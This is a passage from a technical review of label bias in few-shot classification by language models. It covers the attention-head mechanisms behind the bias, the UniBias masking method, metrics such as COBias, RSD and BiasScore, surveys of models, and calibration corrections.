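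A model's standing preference doesn't determine whether it will collapse. Without demonstrations, LLaDA-Base and iLLaDA leaned towards "positive" by similar amounts, with average class probabilities of 0.77 and 0.70. When Guo and Yuan added demonstrations, LLaDA-Base collapsed, while iLLaDA classified the reviews well. Demonstrations can also reverse the preference. LLaDA-Base favoured "moral" over "immoral" at first, but after 30 balanced demonstrations it favoured "immoral" by 8.6 in log-odds. With four labels, the model collapsed to the label it initially favoured in only 144 of 435 cases (33%), compared with 25% by chance. To explain the rest, we need to know what the model does with the demonstrations.

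### How the model reads the demonstrations

Gao and Gao traced this process in three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B). Their prompts paired short sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so the models couldn't use the labels' meaning to choose between them. They measured the margin, the log-odds of the correct label over the other one.

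Researchers used two main kinds of test. In one, they took two prompts that differed in one place, copied some of the internal activity from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed. In the other, they switched off a set of attention heads by replacing each head's output with its average, and compared the effect with switching off random heads from the same layers.

In the proposed mechanism, the vector at each label token stores the label and the class of the sentence before it. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers copy the class there. In Qwen3-4B, replacing one demonstration's sentence with one of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87, but replacing it with another sentence of the same class moved it by only 0.08. So of what the vector stores about the sentence, only the class noticeably affects the answer.

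Other heads compute the class of the query at the end of the prompt. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers then compare this class with the one stored in each slot and copy the labels from the slots that match. If the query is a complaint and the earlier complaints had the label "bar", the reader heads mostly copy "bar". Switching off twenty reader heads lowered the margin by 0.74, while switching off twenty random heads changed it by 0.02.

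Heads in the early layers control this reading by detecting whether any label has appeared twice. If none has, the heads that do the reading put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. The model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six.

The gate responds to the prompt as a whole, so it doesn't easily explain why Reif and Schwartz saw little effect of label imbalance until one label had a single example or none. A prompt with seven examples of one label and one of the other contains a repeated label, so the gate is open, and Gao and Gao found that models can then retrieve even the label that appears once.

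The bias towards the more common label has a simpler explanation, given in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024), which found similar heads in Llama-7B and GPT-J. A head's weights sum to one, so more weight on one demonstration leaves less for the others. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a demonstration of the query's class gets twice the weight of any other. With two demonstrations of each class, the right label gets 4/6 of the weight. With one demonstration of the right class and three of the other, it gets only 2/5, even though the matching demonstration still gets twice the weight of any other. When Yu and Ananiadou removed one demonstration from real prompts, attention moved from its label to the other one, as this account predicts.

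The meaning of label words seems to affect the model's answer through a different mechanism. When Gao and Gao used the classes' own names as labels, such as "animal" and "food", Qwen3-4B's margin rose to 5.4. By swapping the two names, they separated the part of the margin that followed the demonstrations (2.9) from the part that followed the words' meanings (2.5). The second part came largely from outside the lookup mechanism. Switching off most of the feed-forward layers reduced the margin by 3.8 with meaningful labels and by 1.1 with arbitrary ones. The part that follows meaning favours "animal" only for sentences about animals, so it isn't an offset, but it fits the idea in *UniBias* that feed-forward layers hold much of what the model associates with a word.

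### The last label and the brakes on it

Zhou and colleagues link the preference for the most recent label to particular attention heads. They gave Llama-2 7B one positive and one negative review as demonstrations, followed by 40 queries, half from each class. Head 29 in layer 16 put much more weight on the final demonstration than on the first, whatever the query's class, even when they swapped the demonstrations. Its contribution to the label scores also favored the final demonstration's label.

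Head 19 in the same layer gave the two demonstrations about equal weight on average. For each query, it usually gave more weight to the demonstration with the matching label, and choosing the label of the more heavily weighted demonstration would have classified 35 of the 40 queries correctly. So one head can supply offset while another in the same layer supplies evidence. Other heads favour the first item. On multiple-choice questions, Zhou and colleagues found a head that favoured the first option regardless of which option was correct, which adds to the model's separate bias toward the letter "A".

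Yu and Ananiadou trace the preference for late labels to attention heads, whose weights depend partly on a token's position in the prompt. In the heads they studied, this dependence favoured later labels. Removing the positional part from 12 heads reduced the spread of accuracy across example orders by 23% in Llama-7B and 11% in GPT-J. Most of the order effect remained, and they attribute some of it to earlier layers.

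In the reader heads that Gao and Gao found, attention scores also rise from the first slot to the last, by 0.5 to 0.85. With everything else equal, this gives the last label about 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first. But another 24 heads in Qwen3-4B, which Gao and Gao call brakes, lower the score of the most recent label.

On prompts with twelve demonstrations, switching off the brakes raised the margin by 1.39, nearly tripling it, while switching off 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. In Llama-3.2-3B, the rise was 1.90, compared with 0.12 for random heads. Qwen3-4B favoured whichever label came last when its brakes were off. With the brakes on, reordering the demonstrations no longer changed the average margin, but it still moved the margin by more than 1 on half of the individual prompts.

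Removing the brakes raised the average margin by 1.39, which suggests that they do more than cancel recency bias. Suppose the last label gets a bonus of *r*, and *m* is the margin without it. The margin is then *m* + *r* when the last label is correct and *m* − *r* when it's wrong. If each happens half the time, the average is *m*, so cancelling the bonus wouldn't change it. The brakes must therefore also be holding down correct answers, which fits Gao and Gao's description of them as heads that push against a label the model is copying. A larger margin also doesn't imply less bias, because removing the brakes made the model favour the right label more strongly on average while making it more dependent on order.

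The two studies are compatible, though one finds a head that appears to cause recency bias and the other finds heads that cancel it. In Gao and Gao's models, the readers push the answer towards the last label, much as head 29 does, and the cancelling heads, or brakes, push it away. The bias in the answers is the net effect, so its size and even its direction could differ between models and prompts.

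The two studies also used very different models and prompts. Zhou and colleagues looked for recency heads in a 2023 model, with one demonstration per class and ordinary label words. Gao and Gao measured the brakes in newer models, with twelve demonstrations and arbitrary labels. According to Gao and Gao, the gate should stay mostly closed when a prompt has one demonstration per class. But the gate is weak in Llama-3.2-3B, which still gave a label on 67% of prompts with no repeated label, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B. A direct test would be to look for brakes in Llama-2. If older models had weaker brakes, that might help explain why order mattered more in GPT-3 than in newer models, but neither study tested this.

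Overly strong suppression of label copying might also explain one of Guo and Yuan's odd results, in which adding a final demonstration of a label to an alternating prompt made the model choose that label less often. But it doesn't explain their results with grouped prompts, where the models answered "modern" after several "modern" examples at the end of the prompt.

### Masking the biased parts

UniBias is also a method for removing label bias. It looks for feed-forward vectors and attention heads that meet three criteria, using a set of texts from the task:

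- **Relatedness:** the part's scores for the label words add up to more than a threshold, so it has something to do with the labels.
- **Bias:** its scores favour some labels over others.
- **Low variance:** its contribution hardly changes from one text to the next, relative to its average.

The third criterion separates offset from evidence. A useful head may strongly favour "positive" on one review, but it should favour "negative" on another.

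The method then sets the contribution of the parts it has found to zero. To choose the thresholds, it tries many combinations and keeps the one that makes the average label scores most even on 20 labelled texts per class. It uses the labels only to ensure that the classes are equally common. On balanced datasets, about twice as many unlabelled texts worked about as well. After this search, classifying a text takes no more computation than before, but the user needs access to the model's internals.

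The published formula for the bias criterion contains a mistake. For a text with label scores *g*<sub>1</sub>, …, *g*<sub>c</sub> and mean score *μ*, it averages the differences *g*<sub>j</sub> − *μ* over the labels. Those differences always sum to zero:

(*g*<sub>1</sub> − *μ*) + … + (*g*<sub>c</sub> − *μ*) = *cμ* − *cμ* = 0

With scores of 3 and 1, for example, the differences from the average are +1 and −1, which cancel. The formula as printed therefore gives every part of the model a bias of zero, so no part could exceed a positive threshold. Taking absolute values fixes this and gives a bias of 1 in the example. Zhou and colleagues probably intended this, since their text describes the criterion as a deviation from the average. The experiments must have used a working version, so the mistake doesn't undermine the results, but it matters to anyone who implements the method from the paper.

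A smaller problem is that the low-variance formula divides the standard deviation by the mean, so a part with a negative mean gets a negative value and counts as low-variance under any positive threshold, however much it varies.

The criteria could also wrongly select a head that counteracts recency bias. All queries in a test share the same demonstrations, so a head that always lowers the score of the last demonstration's label would look biased and nearly constant. Masking it would make recency bias worse. The relatedness criterion and the search for even label scores both offer some protection, the former because a head that lowers a label's score has a lower total. It is not known whether UniBias ever masks such a head.

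Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets, including ones for sentiment, topics, inference and multiple-choice questions. They used five different sets of demonstrations, each with one demonstration per class, and compared the method with three corrections that adjust only the output probabilities. The table shows each method's average accuracy and how often it did worse than the uncorrected model across the 24 combinations of dataset and model.

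| Method | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Times worse than no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 67.1% | 72.5% | – |
| Contextual calibration | 68.5% | 73.1% | 9 of 24 |
| Domain-context calibration | 68.7% | 72.1% | 9 of 24 |
| Prototypical calibration | 66.8% | 72.6% | 9 of 24 |
| UniBias | 70.5% | 75.5% | 1 of 24 |

UniBias raised accuracy by about 3 points on average, but the gains were uneven. With the larger model, accuracy on COPA, a set of 100 questions about causes and effects, rose from 67.5% to 83.2%, which accounts for over two fifths of the average gain. With the smaller model, UniBias was the best method on six datasets, tied for best on two and behind on four. It also lowered accuracy less often, which may matter more to a user than the higher average.

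UniBias also made the results steadier. On SST-2 film reviews, the standard deviation across sets of demonstrations fell from 6.0 points to 0.6 in the smaller model. In separate tests that varied the demonstrations, their order or the template, accuracy varied by 8 to 26 points without UniBias and by less than 4 with it.

The comparison wasn't quite even, because UniBias had 20 texts per class for choosing its thresholds, while contextual calibration uses no task data. But prototypical calibration had 200 per class and did worse, so extra data can't fully explain the results. The tests didn't include batch calibration, which already existed, and Llama-2 is now an old model.

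Masking only attention heads raised the smaller model's average by 2.6 points, and masking only feed-forward vectors raised it by 1.3. Zhou and colleagues see the two as complementary. On SST-2, though, masking either one alone gave 94.2%, compared with 94.5% for both and 87.2% for neither. If the heads and vectors each caused a separate share of the bias, masking one should have left the other's share in place. Perhaps any change that moves the offset by roughly the right amount repairs the classifier, whether or not it removes the original cause.

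Zhou and colleagues also masked the same eight heads on six tasks, choosing heads that the method had often flagged, including head 29 in layer 16. This raised average accuracy from 70.8% to 74.0%, close to the 74.8% from searching for heads separately on each task. The result suggests that some heads in Llama-2 7B are biased across many tasks, though a stricter test would choose the heads on one group of tasks and mask them on another.

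A further control is to mask the same number of random parts from the same layers. Gao and Gao did this for their heads, but Zhou and colleagues did not report it. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) shows why this matters by auditing similar methods for finding heads responsible for social bias. In two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the score meant to identify biased heads depended mostly on the prompt. None of the sets of heads that Alam masked reduced the rate of unfair answers, and masking random heads gave such varied results that a single random set would have been a poor comparison. Social bias is a different problem, and UniBias did improve accuracy on its own task. But without the random control, that improvement is better evidence that masking works than that the masked parts caused the bias.

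## How is label bias measured, and how common is it?

Researchers measure label bias from either a model's decisions or the probabilities behind them. Measures based on decisions need only the predicted and true labels, so they work even when a model's probabilities aren't available. Measures based on probabilities can detect a bias before it changes any decision. The two kinds of measure can give conflicting results, even about whether training a model as an assistant makes it more or less biased.

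### Measures based on decisions

Lin and You (2024), in *COBias and Debias*, gave Llama-2-13B one demonstration and had it sort 5,000 news stories from the AGNews dataset into four topics. The confusion matrix below counts how often stories of each true topic received each label. In each cell, the first number is for the uncorrected model, and the second is for the same model after a correction that multiplies each class probability by a weight fitted on labelled examples.

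| True topic | "World" | "Sports" | "Business" | "Tech" | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World (1,286) | 1,093 → 1,100 | 64 → 50 | 126 → 67 | 3 → 69 | 85.0% → 85.5% |
| Sports (1,270) | 9 → 16 | 1,247 → 1,240 | 14 → 11 | 0 → 3 | 98.2% → 97.6% |
| Business (1,204) | 25 → 44 | 4 → 2 | 1,167 → 1,028 | 8 → 130 | 96.9% → 85.4% |
| Tech (1,240) | 156 → 55 | 27 → 7 | 822 → 138 | 235 → 1,040 | 19.0% → 83.9% |
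| Total predicted | 1,283 → 1,215 | 1,342 → 1,299 | 2,129 → 1,244 | 246 → 1,242 | |

The uncorrected model labelled 74.8% of the stories correctly, but it labelled two thirds of the tech stories "business". The correction raised overall accuracy to 88.2%. The model then labelled 805 more tech stories correctly and 139 fewer business stories, with almost no change in the other categories.

The measure of unevenness that Reif and Schwartz used in their tests of demonstrations is the relative standard deviation of class accuracy, or RSD:

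RSD = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*A*<sub>i</sub> − *A*)² ] / *A*

Here *N* is the number of classes, *A*<sub>i</sub> is the accuracy of class *i*, and *A* is overall accuracy. Before the correction, the four class accuracies differ from the overall accuracy of 0.748 by +0.102, +0.233, +0.221 and −0.559. The square root of the average squared difference is 0.326, and dividing by 0.748 gives an RSD of 0.44. After the correction, the RSD is 0.06.

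Lin and You's own measure, Contextual Oddity Bias or COBias, is the average gap in accuracy over all pairs of classes:

COBias = [ 2 / *N*(*N* − 1) ] Σ<sub>i<j</sub> | *A*<sub>i</sub> − *A*<sub>j</sub> |

The four classes form six pairs, with accuracy gaps of 13.2, 11.9, 66.0, 1.3, 79.2 and 78.0 percentage points. COBias is the average of these gaps, 41.6 points. The correction lowers it to 6.9 points.

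A narrower version looks at only one gap per class. The "odd class" of a class is the wrong label that its members receive most often, so the odd class of tech is business. The single-odd-class COBias averages the accuracy gaps between each class and its odd class:

COBias<sub>single</sub> = (1/*N*) Σ | *A*<sub>odd(i)</sub> − *A*<sub>i</sub> |

It falls from 25.8 points to 4.2. This version is based on the confusions the model actually makes, but the gap in accuracy doesn't always reflect the confusion. For example, the odd class of business is world, which has lower accuracy than business, so business stories mislabeled as "world" can't explain the 11.9-point gap between them. Lin and You acknowledge this problem and prefer the version with all pairs.

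The last measure ignores which stories the model got right and compares only the totals:

share distance = ½ Σ | predicted share of *y* − true share of *y* |

Bhatt and Ivanova used this measure, as did Dikaios and colleagues in their tests with one demonstration. The uncorrected model labeled 42.6% of the stories "business", when the true share was 24.1%, and 4.9% "tech", when the true share was 24.8%. The share distance was 0.20, meaning one prediction in five would have to change for the totals to match the true ones. The correction reduced it to 0.01.

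### What these measures miss

With two equally common classes, the measures all depend on the gap between the two class accuracies. COBias is the gap itself, the share distance is half of it, and RSD is the gap divided by the sum of the two accuracies. With more classes, the measures differ much more. The table compares the AGNews results with the scores of a model that gives every text the same label, assuming all classes are equally common.

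| Measure | AGNews before | AGNews after | Full collapse, 2 classes | 4 classes | 14 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSD | 0.44 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 3.61 |
| COBias (points) | 41.6 | 6.9 | 100 | 50 | 14.3 |
| COBias, single odd class (points) | 25.8 | 4.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Share distance | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

COBias can fairly compare a model before and after a correction on one task, but not tasks with different numbers of classes. When a model gives every text the same label in a 14-class task, 13 classes have an accuracy of zero, so 78 of the 91 pairs of classes show no gap in accuracy. The worst possible bias therefore scores only 14.3 points. On the 14-topic DBPedia dataset, Lin and You measured a COBias of 16.2 points for Llama-2-13B, slightly more than a model that gave every text the same label would score, even though Llama-2-13B classified 88.6% of the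 texts correctly.

*Discovering the Hidden Role of Gini Index In Prompt-based Classification* (2026) proposes using the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality. Under the standard formula, the index equals COBias divided by the average class accuracy, times (*N* − 1)/(2*N*). For a model that gives every input the same label, the index is 1 − 1/*N*, which rises with the number of classes, whereas COBias falls.

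The share distance has a different weakness because opposite errors cancel out. Suppose a test has 900 harmless texts and 100 hateful ones, and the model mislabels 50 of each. The predicted totals match the true totals, but accuracy is 94% on the harmless texts and 50% on the hateful ones.

Rare classes also hardly affect it. Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label Bengali social media comments. The models marked 1.85% of comments as hateful, compared with 9.2% in a reference based on human judgement, and they missed 79% of the hateful ones. The share distance is only 0.07. (The instructions told the models to answer "No" when unsure, so this isn't evidence of a preference of their own.)

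RSD and COBias have a more basic problem, which is that class accuracies can differ even when the model has no preference for a label. Suppose a model mistook half of the business stories for tech and half of the tech stories for business, but got the other topics right. With four equal classes, COBias would be 33 points, even though the model overused no label and only had trouble telling two topics apart. In the real matrix, 822 tech stories were labelled "business" and only eight business stories were labelled "tech", so a preference is the better explanation. The share distance is therefore worth reporting alongside RSD or COBias. None of these measures shows whether equal class accuracies are the right goal, which depends on the task.

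### Measures based on probabilities

BiasScore is Reif and Schwartz's other measure, the distance between a model's average class probabilities and an even split:

BiasScore = ½ Σ | *p̄*(*y*) − 1/*N* |

Reif and Schwartz calculate *p̄*(*y*) by averaging the probability of label *y* over the texts in each true class, then averaging across classes so that common classes don't count for more. They adapted the measure from Fei and colleagues' random-word test, which can't show the bias left after a correction that also uses random words. They therefore use real, held-out texts.

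BiasScore can't be calculated from a confusion matrix, which doesn't contain the necessary probabilities, and a model can look much more biased by one measure than by the other. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on every question, its BiasScore is only 0.05, but it never answers "no". Another model might give "yes" a probability of 0.99 whenever "yes" is correct and 0.45 whenever "no" is correct. On a balanced test, it makes no errors but has a BiasScore of 0.22.

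Guo and Yuan instead average the log-odds of the two label words over all the queries:

mean log-odds = (1/*n*) Σ log [ P(label 1 | *x*<sub>i</sub>, *C*) / P(label 2 | *x*<sub>i</sub>, *C*) ]

On a balanced test, the mean log-odds estimates the model's offset, if we assume the query parts average zero. Its sign shows which label the model prefers, which RSD, COBias and BiasScore don't show. But it handles only two labels at a time, and it doesn't measure how much the log-odds vary from query to query. A mean of 3 indicates collapse if every query scores between 2 and 4, but not if half of them score 8 and half score −2. The model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 has mean log-odds of only 0.2, which looks harmless even though the model answers "yes" to every query.

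### Detecting label collapse

Accuracy alone can't reveal label collapse on a balanced two-class test because it is the average of the two class accuracies. A model that gets 100% on one class and 0% on the other has an overall accuracy of 50%, the same as a model that gets 75% and 25% or one that guesses at random. Their COBias scores are 100, 50 and 0 points, respectively.

Guo and Yuan tested whether the mean log-odds could predict collapse, which they defined as a model giving the same label in at least 80% of its written answers. They predicted a collapse whenever the mean was above 3 or below −3. At these cut-offs, one label is about 20 times as probable as the other. Over 1,502 combinations of model, label words and demonstrations, 92.5% of the predicted collapses were real (the precision), and the rule predicted 84.7% of all collapses (the recall). With cut-offs from 2 to 5 and stricter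 or looser definitions of collapse, precision ranged from 77% to 99% and recall from 52% to 95%.

These are good results, but collapse was very common in this test. Guo and Yuan report 64 false alarms, which together with the precision and recall implies that about 930 of the 1,502 combinations collapsed. The check raised a false alarm for about 11% of the combinations that didn't collapse. If only one prompt in ten collapsed, fewer than half of the alarms would be correct at the same error rates. Many of the combinations also differ only in how many demonstrations they contain, so the 1,502 tests are not all independent.

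Some of the errors occurred because a model's probabilities didn't match its written answers. With "safe" and "unsafe" as labels, the chat-tuned diffusion model LLaDA-Instruct caused 17 of the false alarms, because its probabilities indicated a collapse that didn't appear in its answers. With "true" and "false", there were 15 cases where the answers collapsed but the probabilities didn't indicate it.

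Anyone who can run a model on a few hundred queries can check for collapse by counting how often it gives each label. If the classes are known to be about equally common, this doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Guo and Yuan argue that detecting collapse requires a measurement from inside the model, which seems too strong, since their own definition of collapse only involves counting answers. The log-odds are more useful for measuring how far the decision boundary would have to move.

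### A survey of 279 tasks

Reif and Schwartz conducted the broadest survey of label bias so far, testing ten models on 279 English classification and multiple-choice tasks. The largest groups were sentiment analysis (39 tasks), text categorization (30) and toxic language detection (25). The models were Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Falcon (7 and 40 billion), each in a base version and one further trained to follow instructions. Most tasks had 1,000 test texts, and the prompts contained up to 16 demonstrations.

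With two demonstrations or none, the Llama-2 base models had an average RSD of around 0.9. In a balanced two-class task, this could mean class accuracies of 95% and 5%. The instruction-tuned versions had an RSD of 0.6 or more. Reif and Schwartz say that eight demonstrations reduced RSD to around 0.4, and that adding more hardly reduced it further.

Their detailed results for eight demonstrations show that 0.4 describes the tuned models and Mistral, but not the Llama-2 base models:

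| Model | F1 | RSD | BiasScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, base | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.077 |
| Llama-2 7B, tuned | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.141 |
| Llama-2 13B, base | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.088 |
| Llama-2 13B, tuned | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.134 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.064 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.085 |

The tuned Llama-2 models may have had an unfair advantage, because their training probably included some of the test tasks.

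Instruction tuning lowered RSD in all three pairs but raised BiasScore. Reif and Schwartz explain that the tuned models became more confident about some classes than others, and they conclude that a subtler bias remains. But a general rise in confidence can produce the same pattern even when a model becomes less biased in every practical sense. Consider an invented model on a balanced set of reviews, before and after tuning:

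| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| P("positive") for positive reviews | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| P("positive") for negative reviews it gets right | 0.46 (30% of them) | 0.05 (70% of them) |
| P("positive") for negative reviews it gets wrong | 0.52 (70% of them) | 0.95 (30% of them) |
| Class accuracies | 100% and 30% | 100% and 70% |
| RSD | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Share distance | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| BiasScore | 0.06 | 0.15 |

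The tuned model makes fewer than half as many errors on negative reviews as the base model, but each error adds 0.95 to the total for "positive" instead of 0.52. The base model's many errors barely affect BiasScore because its probabilities are all close to one half. When classes are balanced, BiasScore approaches the share distance as probabilities approach zero and one, and in the tuned model the two are equal. A low BiasScore can therefore mean either that a model is unbiased or that its probabilities are close to one half.

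Reif and Schwartz estimated BiasScore from only 32 texts per task, so chance also inflates it. A very confident model that gets 80% of each of two classes right has no bias, but with 16 texts per class its BiasScore would average about 0.06, because random imbalances in either direction count as positive. A less confident model would have less of this noise, so some of the rise after tuning could be an artefact. The published averages don't show how much.

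Lin and You's smaller survey covered seven tasks, two of them biomedical. With one demonstration, average COBias was 50.3 points for GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), 37.2 for Llama-2-7B and 40.5 for Llama-2-13B, so the larger Llama was no better. Giving the 13B model five random demonstrations hardly changed its average (39.2), but giving it one demonstration of each class lowered it to 25.6. This fits the earlier finding that models do worst when a label has few or no examples in the prompt. The averages combine tasks with 2 to 14 classes, so they are mainly useful for comparisons on the same tasks.

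### Newer open models

Bhatt and Ivanova measured the share distance in 12 open models from three more recent families: Falcon3 (3 and 10 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion), each with a base and a tuned version. They used ten balanced datasets of yes–no questions, natural language inference and four-option multiple choice. The few-shot prompts had a one-line instruction and two demonstrations. The larger and the tuned versions usually spread their answers more evenly, consistent with the trend in RSD.

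The results varied a lot by question type. The table shows the average of their results for Llama 3.1 8B within each type. It also gives the score for full collapse, because this maximum depends on the number of options.

| Question type | Base | Tuned | Full collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes–no (4 datasets) | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Inference, three labels (2 datasets) | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Multiple choice, four options (4 datasets) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

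The tuned version had a lower share distance and higher accuracy on all ten datasets. The worst case was the base model on bAbI, a set of simple reading questions, with a share distance of 0.41 and an accuracy of 59.0%. The two answers were correct equally often, so the model's accuracy must have been about 100% on one class and 18% on the other.

On yes–no questions, all 12 models leaned towards "No", even though the second demonstration was a "Yes" and recency should have favoured that answer. On the inference questions, the models had to answer 0 for entailment, 1 for neutral or 2 for contradiction. They mostly leaned strongly towards 1, the only label that neither demonstration used, so these preferences can't come from copying the labels in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B never answered 2.

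Larger size and tuning usually help, but not always. Gemma 3 27B had the strongest preference for 1 of all the models on the inference questions. Guo and Yuan found that tuning made one diffusion model worse. In tests of sorting news stories with label words that named the topics, LLaDA-Base collapsed in 11 of 45 tests and its chat-tuned version in 26.

### Larger and closed models

There are few measurements of label bias in few-shot prompts for the largest or closed models of 2026. Hidden probabilities are only part of the reason, since RSD, COBias and the share distance need just the answers. Lin and You used this approach on GPT-3.5 in a test of how pairs of drugs interact. The model gave the label "Interaction" to 41% of the descriptions, when it was correct for under 2%. (The question itself contained the word "interaction", which may have contributed.)

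*Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026) tested how well two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, could classify students' learning styles from their conversations with an AI. It used 60 labelled examples. On one of the three scales, Gemini reached 73% accuracy, which was lower than it would have scored by always choosing the more common style. On that scale, both models' balanced accuracy, which counts each class equally, was well below their scores weighted by class size.

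*UA-Legal-Bench* (2026) covers more recent models and shows that accuracy can be misleading when one class dominates. Nemotron Super 3 had the highest accuracy without demonstrations, 62.3%, at predicting the outcomes of Ukrainian court cases. It correctly predicted 97% of the "granted" cases but none of the "guilty" ones. Adding demonstrations had mixed effects across models on this task.

Two larger studies used no demonstrations, so they concern the label preferences that models have before they see any examples. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models yes–no questions, such as whether something that will "probably" happen "might" happen. They turned step-by-step reasoning off or kept it low where possible. They then subtracted accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "No" from accuracy on questions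 whose correct answer was "Yes". The absolute value of this difference is COBias for two classes. The table shows the difference separately for affirmative questions ("Is it true that…?") and negated ones ("Is it false that…?").

| Model | All questions | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −25 | +2 | −51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +10 | +35 | −15 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −34 | −22 | −47 |
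| GPT-oss-120B | −32 | −16 | −48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −20 | 0 | −39 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | +84 | +97 | +72 |

The smallest model in the table fits Hasan and colleagues' conclusion that most models have a fixed preference for "Yes" or "No", but the strongest models do not. Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B had almost no gap on affirmative questions, and Sonnet 4.6's preference reversed between the two forms. Opus answered "Yes" to 10% of questions when the negation was in the adjective ("Is it incorrect that…?") and to 66% when it was a separate word ("Is it not correct that…?"). The latter wording can sound like a request for agreement, so the model may be misreading the question rather than favouring a word.

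Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten closed models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning. Because the questions were moral dilemmas with no agreed answers, Huang could not measure class accuracy and looked for contradictions instead. A model that answers "yes" when asked if it approves of an action should answer "no" when asked if it opposes it. If it answers "no" both times, something other than its judgement of the action is affecting the answer. Showing the options in both orders separates a preference for a word from a preference for a position. Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B" reveals any remaining preference for the affirmative verdict.

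On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning preferred the word "no" (−0.70) and, less strongly, the option printed last (−0.21). GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no preference between the words (−0.03), but it preferred the affirmative verdict, whatever its label (+0.42). A test that only reversed the question would have missed this. Huang found at least one statistically significant preference in every configuration. That finding alone is weak evidence, because Huang tested each configuration for several preferences without adjusting for the number of tests, but preferences as large as those of Sonnet 4.5 and Luna are very unlikely to be chance. Newer models weren't consistently less biased, although Claude Opus 5's preferences were all small when it used maximum reasoning.

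## How do corrections without labelled data work, and how well?

Masking biased heads requires access to a model's internals, but moving its decision boundary requires only the label probabilities. Several methods do this without any labelled examples beyond those already in the prompt. They subtract a reference value from each label's log-probability and choose the label with the highest result:

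score(*y*) = log P(*y* | *x*, *C*) − *r*(*y*)

The reference *r*(*y*) estimates how strongly the model favours label *y* regardless of the query. With two labels, only the difference between the two reference values matters, and it should equal the offset. The table shows where each method gets its reference.

| Method | Input that supplies the reference | Demonstrations kept? | Extra model runs |
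|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string | yes | 3 per prompt |
| Mutual-information score, original | a short string such as "because" | there are none | 1 per answer option |
| Mutual-information score, few-shot version | the query itself | no | 1 per query |
| Domain-context calibration | 20 strings of random words from the task's texts | yes | 20 per prompt |
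| Batch calibration | the real queries | yes | none |

### Where the reference values come from

Contextual calibration is one of the two oldest methods in the table. Zhao and colleagues replace the query with "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string in turn, average the three resulting sets of class probabilities, and divide every later prediction by that average. They chose these three inputs because the combination gave the best results on one collection of news stories, then used it for all their other tasks.

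Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) started from a different problem in *Surface Form Competition*. One of their multiple-choice questions asks what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model may put much of its probability on "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. That leaves little for "Whirlpool bath", so a wrong option with a more common name can score higher.

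One correction divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short string that only signals the kind of task. For "The bar closed because", with options such as "it was 3am", the string is "because". The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information between the question and the answer, which measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. Each option gets its own reference value, so the method works even when every question has different options.

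Holtzman and colleagues designed the score mainly for prompts without demonstrations. To apply it to few-shot prompts, Guo and Yuan changed the reference to the model's answer to the same query with the demonstrations removed. The subtraction leaves only what the demonstrations changed, which has two drawbacks. If a model already classifies a review as positive without demonstrations, with log-odds of 2.0, and the demonstrations raise that to 2.5, the corrected score is only 0.5, which discards most of the evidence. The score also keeps any offset that the demonstrations introduced.

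Domain-context calibration, from Fei and colleagues, aims to account for the bias that comes from a task's vocabulary. It replaces the query with a string of random words from the unlabelled texts, like the strings that revealed domain-label bias, and averages the class probabilities over 20 such strings. Fei and colleagues found that 50 unlabelled texts were enough to supply the words on the four datasets they checked.

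In batch calibration, Zhou and colleagues (a team mostly at Google, not the group behind *UniBias*) use the model's average scores over the real queries as the reference, instead of its scores on artificial inputs. If the evidence for the different labels cancels out across those queries, the average equals the offset. The correction takes almost no extra compute because the model has already produced the scores. When queries arrive in small batches, the method can update a running average with each batch.

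### One example, two corrections

The five invented reviews from earlier, with an offset of 0.8 towards "positive", can show how the two main methods work. Suppose the placeholder gives the same offset as "N/A" did in GPT-3. Contextual calibration then subtracts 0.48 from every review's log-odds. Batch calibration subtracts their average:

(2.8 + 1.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 − 1.2) / 5 = 0.62

| Review | True label | Log-odds | After contextual calibration | After batch calibration |
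|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joy from start to finish. | positive | +2.8 | +2.32 | +2.18 |
| Pleasant enough. | positive | +1.1 | +0.62 | +0.48 |
| A few good scenes, not many. | negative | +0.3 | −0.18 | −0.32 |
| Handsome but slow. | negative | +0.1 | −0.38 | −0.52 |
| Dull and far too long. | negative | −1.2 | −1.68 | −1.82 |

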